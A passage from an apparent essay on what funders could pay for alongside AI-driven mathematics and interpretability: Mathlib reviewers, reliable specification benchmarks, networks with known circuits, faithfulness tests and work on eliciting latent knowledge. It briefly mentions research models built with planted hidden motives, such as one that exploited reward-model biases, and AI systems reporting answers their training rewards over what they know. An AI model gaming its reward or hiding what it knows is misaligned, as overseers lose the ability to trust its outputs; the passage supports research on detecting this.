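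Proof libraries used to be an equally clear complement. The AI for Math Fund has $31.5 million for datasets, tools and other projects that no single laboratory is likely to undertake (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2025). Alex Gerko, founder of the trading company XTX Markets, gave another $10 million to the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*. In November 2026, Axiom's agents then translated about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

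AI can now both use Mathlib, the library of formalized mathematics, and write additions to it, so paying people to write them by hand has become a poor investment. But someone still has to decide whether the definitions are right and easy to build on, since a bad early choice affects everything that uses it. Part of Mathlib's funding pays professional reviewers, which looks like a better use of the money now than when people wrote all the proofs.

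Benchmarks with trustworthy answers are another complement. About half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong, and training a model against such references teaches it to repeat the mistakes. ARIA gives grants of up to £500,000 for small projects, including FV-Spec, a large benchmark of software specifications, according to its *Mathematics for Safe AI*. Galois, a formal methods company, also wants to start with benchmarks, then connect existing verification tools so that they work across programming languages.

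Interpretability researchers most need networks whose workings they already know. The ones Khan and colleagues used were so small that results on them were a poor guide to real circuits. A funder could pay for larger networks with known circuits, or for more models with planted motives, like the one that exploited biases in reward models. Such networks would stay useful as agents improve, at least until models changed so much that their circuits no longer resembled the old ones.

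Tests of faithfulness are just as important. A test that rejects more wrong explanations raises the share of accepted explanations that are correct, which paying for more agents doesn't do. Haklay and colleagues made an early attempt with a test that swaps attention heads. Hidden prediction tasks and comparisons with untrained networks would also help, and might settle part of the dispute between Goodfire and Neel Nanda over how many neurons have a single meaning.

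Some complements help both fields. One of ARIA's small grants pays for work to formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when its training rewards a different answer. A good definition would give interpretability researchers something to test their tools against. It would also be a first step towards a specification of honesty, which someone has to write before a prover can use it.
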